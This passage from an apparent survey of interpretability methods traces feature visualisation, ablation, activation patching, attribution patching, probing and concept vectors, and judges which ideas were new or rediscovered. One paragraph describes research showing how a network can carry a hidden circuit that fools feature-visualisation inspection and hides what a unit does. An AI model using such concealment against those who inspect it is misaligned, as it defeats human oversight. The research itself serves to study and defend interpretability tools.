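Yosinski and colleagues built a tool that displays every unit's activity live as a person moves things in front of a webcam. One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded most strongly to dog faces, but it also responded to the flowers on a blanket. The nine photographs that excited it most contained no flowers, so anyone relying on them would have missed that second response. The synthesised images did show traces of flowers.

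A search that starts from noise tends to blend such cases into one muddled picture. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) separated them by changing the starting point. For a hidden unit, they took the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that excited it most and arranged them on a two-dimensional map so that images with similar activation vectors lay close together. They divided the map into clusters, averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each, and began a search from each average. For the output unit "grocery store", this gave separate pictures of rows of produce, a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park.

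The images for each output unit showed different sides of one concept, but hidden units in the two layers before the output often seemed to mix several concepts. The synthesised images for one hidden unit combined a turtle with a scuba diver, and the 15 photographs that excited it most also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues knew of no earlier report of this. They suggested that the unit might stand for "something underwater", that it might be a true mixture, or that their clusters were impure. They tried two other methods, but neither showed which explanation was right.

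This was four years before "Zoom In" made polysemantic units a central problem. Olah and colleagues cite the 2016 paper for the word "multifaceted", and their glossary treats polysemantic units as a special case of multifaceted ones. They do not mention that the 2016 paper had already reported hidden units of this kind. They go further by arguing that their cat-and-car unit does not respond to anything cats and cars share, and by proposing superposition as the cause of polysemantic units. Since they cite the earlier paper and add to it, the verdict is "extended". The turtle unit is still a warning that whether a unit counts as polysemantic can depend on whether anyone thinks of a phrase that covers everything it responds to.

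### Curve detectors

It is hard to test thoroughly whether a unit detects dogs, because nobody can generate every possible image of a dog. Curves are easier, since a short program can draw them at any angle and radius. This made them a good test case for Olah's group, which wanted to persuade sceptics that at least some units beyond the first layer have a clear meaning.

The group could build on earlier work in both machine learning and neuroscience. Edge-like filters in the first layer were already a familiar result when Erhan and colleagues wrote in 2009. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had reported by 1962 that cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges at particular orientations, and in 2001 Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor described cells in a monkey's visual cortex tuned to the shape of a boundary. Olah and colleagues cite both studies. Neuroscientists summarise such cells with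 a tuning curve, a plot of a cell's response against one property of the stimulus, such as its angle. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a companion article on units that respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other, calls tuning curves a standard method of neuroscience.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten units in one early layer of InceptionV1. When they rotated photographs that excited one unit, its activity faded as the next unit's rose, so the ten units together cover nearly all orientations. Curves drawn by a program raised the units' activity up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference, but barely visible changes in angle or radius could shift the activity by several standard deviations, so the group called the units fragile.

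They also checked the responses that top examples leave out. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how active the unit was, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. The patches came in equal numbers from each band of the unit's activity. Strong activity nearly always meant a curve. But the unit was active on only 11 per cent of patches, usually weakly, and curves and imperfect curves accounted for just 55 per cent of its average output. The group attributed much of the rest to faint curves that Cammarata had missed, based on a second set of synthesised pictures that showed which earlier units had contributed to the response. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on the kind of picture whose reliability was partly in question, and only one person labelled the patches.

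The remaining evidence came from the weights. Olah and colleagues examined the 5 × 5 grid of weights that connects a simpler curve detector in the preceding layer to a full one of the same orientation. The positive weights are arranged along a curve, so the later unit becomes active when the earlier one detects short pieces of curve along that arc. Earlier detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights in the same places. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then set the weights of an artificial network by hand to follow this account. Its units responded approximately as the trained ones do across a range of radii and orientations.

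Little of this was new on its own. The tuning curves and drawn stimuli were openly borrowed from neuroscience, and Cammarata and colleagues pointed out that 2013 figures by Zeiler and Fergus contained hints of curve detectors. Honglak Lee and colleagues had already used weights to study units in 2008. They pictured second-layer units by adding up the first-layer filters, each multiplied by its connecting weight, and found corner detectors. Erhan and colleagues described that method and objected that it ignores weak connections and the nonlinear step between layers. "Zoom In" does not cite Lee's paper, which could have supported its claim about circuits.

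The rebuilt circuit was new. Lee's sums showed what a unit might detect, whereas setting the weights by hand made it possible to test a stated algorithm against a trained unit's behaviour, using stimuli that were not chosen to favour the algorithm. The rebuilt units only approximate the originals, and "Zoom In" notes that many smaller weights remain unexplained.

The ten units also leave gaps in the range of curve orientations they cover. Cammarata and colleagues found that units responding to curves in two orientations partly fill these gaps. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found more curve detectors in the gaps, along directions that combine several units. Some units that had looked uninterpretable contributed to these interpretable features. The original study was right about the units it examined, but it missed some curve detectors because it searched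 only single units.

### Do the pictures help people?

For more than a decade, researchers judged synthesised images mainly by how good they looked. Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues measured their usefulness in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021). Participants saw reference images that strongly or weakly excited a unit of InceptionV1, then picked which of two new photographs excited it more. They chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthesised references, against 50 per cent for guessing. With ordinary photographs, the baseline, they reached 92 per cent and answered faster. The photographs had an advantage because the test images were photographs too, but the network also processes photographs in normal use.

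Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel used the same kind of task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), collecting more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to understand. None of the newer networks did better than InceptionV1, so the success with curve detectors may apply less to modern vision networks than the researchers behind it hoped.

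Robert Geirhos and colleagues raised a more basic doubt in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). Olah and colleagues had argued that a synthesised image establishes a causal link, because everything in it is there to raise the unit's activity. Geirhos and colleagues built networks in which that link is real but misleading, by adding a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from the unnatural images that arise during the search. The unit still responds normally to photographs, but when it receives a synthesised image, a different pathway controls it and steers the search towards any picture the builder chooses. A developer could use this to hide what a unit does from anyone who inspects it with synthesised images.

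Ordinary networks contain no such trap, but the group found that they too process synthesised images along rather different paths from photographs of the same class. The group also proved that the method is reliable only for a very restricted set of functions. The causal link therefore holds for the synthesised image, and researchers need separate evidence to extend it to photographs. The labelled patches and the rotated photographs provide that evidence for curve detectors, but most units with published synthesised images were never tested in these ways.

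*VITAL* (2025), by Ada Görgün, Bernt Schiele and Jonas Fischer, guides the search so that the synthesised image produces internal activity with the same statistics as real photographs. This targets the mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues exploited, but matching statistics do not guarantee that the network processes both kinds of image the same way.

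## Removing or replacing internal activity

Labels and synthesised images describe what activates a unit, but the rest of the network may not use that activity. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activity. In an ablation, they set a unit's activity to a constant, usually zero, run the network on the same inputs and measure how much worse it performs.

Removing one unit from a finished network shows how much the network depends on that unit while all the others still work. If another unit does the same job, the test may not reveal the removed unit's role at all. For example, if either of two units can switch on an output, removing only one doesn't change that output, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

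The choice of constant also affects the result. If a unit is rarely at zero, setting it to zero gives later layers an unfamiliar input, which causes some of the damage. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that setting units to their average activity did more damage than setting them to zero, although the average seems a safer choice. They tested this in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using whichever constant harms performance least.

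### The dispute over selective units

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to question the attention that researchers were giving to single units. They borrowed an index of selectivity from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

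Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the damage its removal caused. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, so selectivity was almost unrelated to damage. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing unselective ones. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that methods centred on such units, including activation maximisation, might be misleading.

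The correlation of −0.428 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it pools all the layers. Early layers accounted for most of the correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Selectivity also rose with depth while the damage from ablation fell, so pooling could produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any single layer. The index also measures only selectivity for classes. A curve detector would score low, because curves appear in photographs of almost everything. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that their result might not extend to units selective for features of this kind.

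Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but also measured accuracy on each class separately. They used a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered it by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. Such losses barely change an average over 365 equally common classes, since a 23-point drop in one class lowers the average by only 23 / 365 = 0.06 points.

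Looking only at the worst-hit class exaggerates the damage, because with 200 test images per class, some class will always lose a few correct classifications by chance. To allow for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random, as in Network Dissection, removed the resulting directions one at a time, and again recorded the worst-hit class. Removing real units did more damage than removing these random directions. Removing more selective units tended to hurt their worst-hit class more, but selectivity remained a poor guide to the loss in overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found.

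Neither experiment shows whether a network needs selective units in the first place, because ablation removes a unit from a network that has already learned to rely on it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In a network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, a penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. In a CIFAR-10 network, cutting selectivity about twentyfold lowered accuracy by roughly two points. Rewarding selectivity always lowered accuracy, in the extreme case to about 25 per cent. The penalty could in principle just move selectivity from single units to combinations of them, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations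 and found that their selectivity had fallen too.

All three groups can be right because they measured different things. Morcos and colleagues measured the average accuracy of a finished network, Zhou and colleagues its accuracy on single classes, and Leavitt and Morcos the accuracy of networks trained to be less selective. The network that contains the bed unit uses it to recognise bedrooms, but removing the unit barely changes the average accuracy over 365 classes. A network trained differently might recognise bedrooms just as well by using many units.

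That leaves open why selective units form at all. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity in a larger network as it trained on ImageNet. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first few passes through the data and then fell. Penalising it from the start reduced the network's final accuracy, but penalising it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. Selective units in those layers therefore seem to be mostly left over from an earlier stage when the network needed them. In the last block of layers, they stayed important throughout training. Each of these studies cites its predecessors and adds a measurement, so this line of work counts as "extended".

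### Interventions in image generators and language models

Ablation is easier to interpret when a network's output is a picture. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to turn random numbers into realistic images by competing against a second network that tries to tell the images from photographs. The researchers used the overlap score from Network Dissection to find units whose activity coincided with, say, trees in the output. They then forced a set of units off or on:

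image with units off = f(0, r),  image with units on = f(k, r)

Here r is the activity of all the other units, f is the remaining layers, and k is a fixed level of activity typical of the object. The average causal effect is the share of the picture that the object covers with the units on, minus its share with them off, averaged over many images and positions. Most objects depended on several units. To find the best set, the researchers gave each unit a strength between 0 and 1 and adjusted the strengths by gradient descent.

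In a GAN that generated conference rooms, switching off 20 of a layer's 512 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were chosen. The same procedure shrank tables and chairs but rarely removed them. The researchers also spent about ten minutes picking out 20 units that were active in images with visible flaws. Switching these off improved a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units gave 43.17.

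When Bau and colleagues forced the door units on, the network added a door in a style that suited the building, but it almost never added one in the sky or on a tree. Later layers suppressed the signal in those places, though the researchers could not explain how. A unit's effect therefore depends on what else is in the image, and averaging the effect over many images hides this.

The sequel, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), applied the same approach to a scene classifier. The classifier was 81.4 per cent accurate at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Removing the four most important of 512 units, which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, reduced accuracy to 64.0 per cent, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5 per cent. When the researchers instead kept those 20 and removed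 the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7 per cent. Testing a group both by removing it and by keeping only it gives much stronger evidence than removing units one at a time, because a duplicate outside the group would have kept accuracy up when the group was removed. The sequel also returned to GANs. Removing 20 tree units from a generator of church scenes more than halved the area covered by trees, and the generator filled the gaps with plausible walls and windows.

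Language researchers ran causal tests in the same years. In 2018 Mario Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes to predict from a recurrent network's activity whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. They then adjusted the activity until the probe gave the right answer, and the network chose the correct verb form more often. In 2019 Yair Lakretz and colleagues removed the 1,300 units of a recurrent language model one at a time. They found that the model relied on two of them, one for singular and one for plural, to make a verb agree with a distant subject.

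Radford and colleagues used their sentiment unit to steer generated reviews, but a 2019 study that removed the unit found equivocal effects on performance, according to Leavitt and Morcos. Both results can hold if other units also carry sentiment, because the unit could then influence the output without being essential to it.

### Activation patching

Ablation removes everything a unit contributes, which is often more than a researcher wants to test. Suppose the question is how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Zeroing a component might spoil the answer merely because the component helps with English grammar. Activation patching isolates the part that matters by comparing two prompts that are alike in every other respect. The procedure has five steps:

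1. Run the model on the original prompt and record how strongly it prefers "Mary" to "John", usually as the difference between the raw scores of the two words.
2. Run it on a second prompt with a name swapped, and store the activity of every component.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace one component's activity with the stored value and let all later layers recompute.
4. Record how much the preference has changed.
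5. Repeat for each component, and then for many pairs of prompts.

Researchers also do the reverse, copying activity from the original prompt into the network's run on the altered one. Either way, the network receives a value that it produces for a similar input. Both prompts have the same grammar, so a component that handles only grammar has almost the same activity in both, and replacing that activity changes little. The result still depends on which second prompt is chosen, and redundant components can hide each other's effects, as they can in an ablation.

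Jesse Vig and colleagues used the method in 2020 to study gender bias in GPT-2. They compared prompts such as "The nurse said that" and "The man said that", and measured how much of the effect on the next pronoun passed through individual neurons and attention heads (the parallel components of a transformer layer's attention mechanism). In the same year, Atticus Geiger and colleagues swapped activity between inputs to test how a version of BERT handled negation. In the 2022 ROME paper, Kevin Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject of a factual sentence, restored internal activity piece by piece to find where a GPT model recalls the fact, and then edited the weights there.

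Neel Nanda's guide credited ROME, but the verdict on ROME is "extended", because Meng and colleagues cite Vig's work and Yonatan Belinkov is an author of both papers. Recent papers still differ on whom they credit for the method. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites papers from 2021 and 2023, while *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Vig and Geiger. The 2020 papers came out in the same year as "Zoom In", so they are a case of missed credit more than of forgotten history. The method provisionally counts as new in 2020, because the GAN studies inserted a constant and Giulianelli's group inserted an adjusted value, neither taken from another input.

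Geiger and colleagues later developed causal abstraction, a theory of what such swaps can establish. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher believes it first computes the sum of the first two and stores it at a certain place. The researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and replaces the activity at that place with the activity recorded there during a run on 4 + 5 + 6. If the hypothesis is correct, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. A network that stores something else there will usually give another answer. The test requires a specific wrong answer, which is harder to produce by accident than a drop in accuracy.

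In causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, a researcher states which differences between inputs each part of the network should ignore. The researcher then replaces each part's activity with activity from other inputs that differ only in those respects, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

### Skeletonisation and attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized language model, has 1,024 attention heads and about 459,000 MLP neurons, and the whole procedure has to be repeated for each pair of prompts. Attribution patching, which Nanda described in a widely cited post, estimates all the effects together:

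estimated change in M = (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a

Here M is the score, a is the component's activity on the original prompt, and a′ is its activity on the second one. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant between a and a′. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) explains that the method takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

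A special case of this formula dates from the 1980s. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, presented at a conference in 1988, wanted to find the units that a network could do without. They gave two reasons, improving the network's performance and understanding its behaviour. They defined a unit's relevance as the error without the unit minus the error with it. To avoid removing every unit in turn, they attached an "attentional strength" to each, which works as a gain α. As Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, describe it, the units downstream receive αa instead of a, so α = 1 leaves the unit alone and α = 0 removes it. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss L with respect to the gain is

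∂L/∂α = a × ∂L/∂(αa), which equals a × ∂L/∂a when α = 1.

Extending that slope in a straight line from α = 1 to α = 0 gives

relevance = L(α = 0) − L(α = 1) ≈ −∂L/∂α = (0 − a) × ∂L/∂a.

This is attribution patching with a′ = 0 and the loss as the score. The general formula follows if α mixes two activities instead of scaling one, so that the downstream units receive αa + (1 − α)a′. The slope of the loss with respect to α at α = 1 is then (a − a′) × ∂L/∂a, so moving α from 1 to 0 changes the loss by approximately (a′ − a) × ∂L/∂a.

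*Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes some of Mozer and Smolensky's original experiments. In one, a hidden unit's weights followed the correlations between the inputs and the answer, but the relevance measure picked out only the input that mattered. In another, they trained a network with eight hidden units to select one of four input bits, then trimmed it to four units. They also found that the usual squared error worked badly as the loss because its slope is proportional to the remaining error, which makes every unit in a well-trained network look irrelevant. They switched to a linear error, whose slope doesn't shrink this way.

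Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig applied the same derivative to the attention heads of transformers in 2019, and a 2023 paper on automated circuit discovery used their score as a baseline, which linked pruning research to circuit research. Papers on attribution patching mostly trace the method to Nanda, and Zhang and Wang cite neither *Skeletonization* nor any other work on pruning. *Skeletonization* is better known elsewhere in interpretability. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022), *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) and *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) all cite it, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* cites pruning work from 2017 and 2018.

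Whether attribution patching is a rediscovery depends on the baseline. With a zero baseline, it computes the same quantity as Mozer and Smolensky's estimate, so that case is provisionally a rediscovery. Taking the baseline from a second prompt is new, because it measures what a component contributes to one particular distinction, which Mozer and Smolensky did not try to measure.

### When the straight line fails

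A small example shows what can go wrong. A unit with activity 1 feeds a second unit through a weight of 8, and the second unit has a bias of −3. With a gain of α on the first unit, the second unit's activity is

y = 1 / (1 + e^−(8α − 3)).

At α = 1 the second unit receives 5 and its activity is 0.993. At α = 0 it receives −3 and its activity is 0.047. Removing the first unit therefore lowers y by 0.946. At an input of 5, however, the second unit is saturated, so small changes to its input barely change its activity. The slope of y with respect to α at α = 1 is 8 × 0.993 × 0.007, or about 0.053, which is also the estimated drop in y. This is about 18 times too small, and a researcher who ranked units by this estimate would probably discard one that controls almost the whole output.

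Researchers in pruning met the same problem. Mache's software documentation page *Skeletonization* (1995) describes the method as doing for units what Optimal Brain Damage does for connections. Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla introduced Optimal Brain Damage soon after skeletonisation. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, where the slope is zero, and estimated that deleting a weight w would increase the loss by ½hw², where h is the curvature of the loss. *SInGE* (2022) pointed out that a gradient is only valid locally, whereas pruning sets a weight abruptly to zero. It instead adds up the changes along the whole path to zero, an idea from attribution methods.

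Zhang and Wang add a curvature term to attribution patching:

estimated change in M = δ × ∂M/∂a + ½ δ² × ∂²M/∂a², with δ = a′ − a

(For a component with many numbers, the last term becomes ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives.) In the example above, including the last term raises the estimated drop from 0.053 to 0.263, which is still far too low. The second remedy is to divide the change into several steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each. Five steps give 0.972, within 3 per cent of the true value.

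The curvature term has the same form as LeCun's ½hw². But the older formula applies to weights at a minimum of the loss and ignores the slope. It is therefore a different quantity, and Optimal Brain Damage counts as "overlooked" here, not "rediscovered". Zhang and Wang add the finding that most of the error arises in the layers after the patched component, as in the example, and that corrections based on the component's own curvature made the estimates worse.

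They tested the estimates against exact activation patching. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" means sentences like the one about Mary and John, and "facts" means factual statements for the model to complete.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
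|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

The correction works well for names, except where a single step overshoots, but it does little for facts. Errors in attribution patching can change which components are included in a circuit. On the names task, one attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated that effect more than fourfold.

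In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in a small test on GPT-2 that four components accounted for 80 per cent of attribution patching's total error, and that each component's error was similar from prompt to prompt. They measured the components' exact effects on a few prompts and used the errors they found to correct the estimates for other prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error in each component's estimated average effect by 75 to 79 per cent.

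Even exact measurements of single components don't guarantee a good circuit, because components interact. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, tests whole sets of components. It keeps the components that a method ranks highest, replaces the rest with their activity from a second prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. In the first results, gradient-based attribution and learned masks did best at finding circuits.

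Arora and colleagues have since taken first place with a learned mask, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the score has no upper limit: a partial circuit can favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Their method also did well on a measure they introduced that gives more weight to small circuits. The method gives each component a weight between 0 and 1 that mixes its original activity with its activity from the second prompt, and trains the weights so that small sets of components preserve the model's answer. They prove that the first training step yields the activity difference times the gradient, apart from a constant shift. The single-gradient estimate omits the later steps, which account for how components work together.

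## Reading and steering concepts along directions

Activation patching shows which components affect an output, but not what information their activity carries. Many concepts also have no single unit, because a layer represents them across many units. To find such a concept, researchers look for a direction in the space of activation vectors. They can then measure how far an input's activation vector lies along that direction, or push the vector further along it and see how the output changes.

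### Training a linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a small classifier to every layer of an image network. Each of these probes takes the layer's activation vector h and computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each class has its own row in W, and that row is a direction because the class's score rises as h moves along it. Training the probe changes only W and b, not the network. Because a linear probe has no hidden layer, its training can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best one, so poor accuracy reflects the layer rather than an unlucky training run.

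Alain and Bengio tried this on ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe on the pixels misclassified 99 per cent of held-out photographs. The error was 94 per cent after the first block of layers and fell almost steadily to 31 per cent after the last. No layer can contain more information about the photograph than the layer before it, so the probe measures how much of that information a linear classifier can use. The pixels already contain everything needed to recognise a lion, for example, but a linear classifier can't extract it.

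In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) credit three groups with independently introducing linear probes for the inner layers of deep networks: Alain and Bengio in vision, and teams led by Allyson Ettinger and Xing Shi in language. All three papers date from 2016, so this was a simultaneous discovery rather than a rediscovery. Language researchers had already trained linear classifiers on word vectors in 2015.

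In language research, the probe usually predicts a property that nobody trained the network to output. For example, a probe might predict each word's part of speech from a recurrent network's activation vector at that word. By 2019, researchers had used probes to recover tense, sentence length and the grammatical links between words.

### High scores from untrained networks

Alain and Bengio also put probes on a digit-reading network before training, when its weights were still random. The probes' error fell from 8 per cent at the input to 2 per cent in later layers, so accurate probes don't show that the network learned anything.

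Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found the same in language. Their probes, which had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, labelled parts of speech with 93.8 per cent accuracy from an untrained recurrent network and 96.9 per cent from a network trained to predict words in 63 million sentences. When the researchers cut the probes' training data to 1 per cent, accuracy fell to 94.8 per cent with the trained network and 74.5 per cent with the untrained one, which is below the 81.8 per cent achieved by giving every word its most frequent tag.

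The researchers suspected that a probe with plenty of data was memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To check, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from the activation vector, and probes on the untrained network were more accurate than those on any trained one. A random network mixes its inputs without discarding much, so its activations work well for a probe that memorises.

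Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, used random weights to combine pre-trained word vectors into sentence vectors. They compared these with vectors from InferSent, a sentence encoder trained on labelled data, and SkipThought, which took about a month to train. Averaged over ten tasks, InferSent beat the best random encoder by only 1.7 points, and SkipThought scored 0.4 points below the best random encoder, although it used older word vectors. A probe could tell whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural with 84.0 per cent accuracy from a random encoder's vectors, 84.8 from InferSent's and 86.2 from SkipThought's. The gap was wider on tasks where word order mattered, such as detecting whether two adjacent words had been swapped, where the best random encoder scored 62.9 per cent and SkipThought 69.4. The word vectors were themselves trained, so the result shows only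 how little the trained encoders added to them.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang turned the suspicion about memorising into a measurement. They gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. No network could have learned these tags from ordinary text, so a probe can only predict them by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

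(This has nothing to do with the selectivity of single units in the ablation studies.) They tested the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model of 2018:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Large hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points and greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorise. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer scored higher on the control task (93.0 per cent) than on the real one (92.3 per cent).

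Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, at 97.2 against 96.6 per cent, and several groups had taken this as a sign that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But probes on the second layer were more selective, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes exploit this. They rejected Alain and Bengio's comparison of probes to thermometers and compared them instead to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

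Critics agreed that a control was needed but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so a probe does best by pure memorisation and the task bears little resemblance to language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measured how compactly a probe can encode the labels. This penalises memorisation without requiring a search for the right probe size. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the prompt-based probe reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe, but a separate test suggested otherwise. Selectivity scores are therefore hard to compare across very different kinds of probe.

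The idea is still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 main probes beat their controls on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. The average margin was 0.284 for the language model Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper cites Hewitt and Liang and adapts their method, so the verdict is "continued".

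### Testing whether a class depends on a concept

A selective probe shows that a layer contains a concept, but the concept may not affect the rest of the network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) also tested for this effect. Its method, TCAV, starts with a set of photographs that illustrate a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random photographs. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activation vectors in one layer. The "concept activation vector" is the unit vector v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

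Let f(x) be the layer's activation vector for photograph x, and let h be the rest of the network up to the score for "zebra". The directional derivative gives the rate at which the score changes as the activity moves along v:

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Suppose a layer has two units, the gradient of the zebra score is (2, −1), and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so slightly more stripiness would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 out of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

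Any two sets of photographs, even random ones, produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training for each concept, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and kept the concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. Stripes passed this test for the zebra class, and red passed it for fire engines. The vector still depends on the examples someone chooses. When the group sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest.

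The calculation is close to attribution patching, which multiplies the same kind of gradient by the difference between two activation vectors. TCAV multiplies the gradient by v instead, so it has the same weakness where the network curves or saturates. It also uses only the sign of S, so a negligible effect counts as much as a large one. Kim and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio, Szegedy's group and Network Dissection for the idea that directions carry meaning, and add the test of influence, so TCAV is classed as "extended".

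### Arithmetic with words and faces

Other researchers moved along directions instead of measuring the slope. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied the vectors that a recurrent language model learns for its input words. They proposed that pairs of words with the same relationship differ by roughly the same vector. To complete "a is to b as c is to …", they computed

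y = x_b − x_a + x_c

and chose the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with y. The best-known example starts from "king", subtracts "man", adds "woman" and arrives near "queen". On 8,000 grammatical questions, such as "see is to saw as return is to …", the best vectors gave the right word 39.6 per cent of the time. Guessing would almost never succeed, and an older technique based on word co-occurrence reached at most 16.5 per cent. Mikolov and colleagues list Hinton's 1986 paper among the early proposals for such representations, and their measurement extends it.

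The arithmetic is weaker than the example suggests. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, pointed out that most studies exclude the three words in the question from the possible answers. When he allowed them, the nearest word was the starting word in 93 per cent of cases, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" would usually give "king". For plurals, picking the starting word's nearest neighbour was right 70 per cent of the time, and subtracting the difference between the other two words instead of adding it was right 45 per cent of the time. The full method still beat these baselines in every category, so the direction carries some information. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) traced the problem mainly to the differences between paired words, which vary too much from pair to pair to support the arithmetic. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*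 (2025) adds that accuracy drops as the words in a question become less similar.

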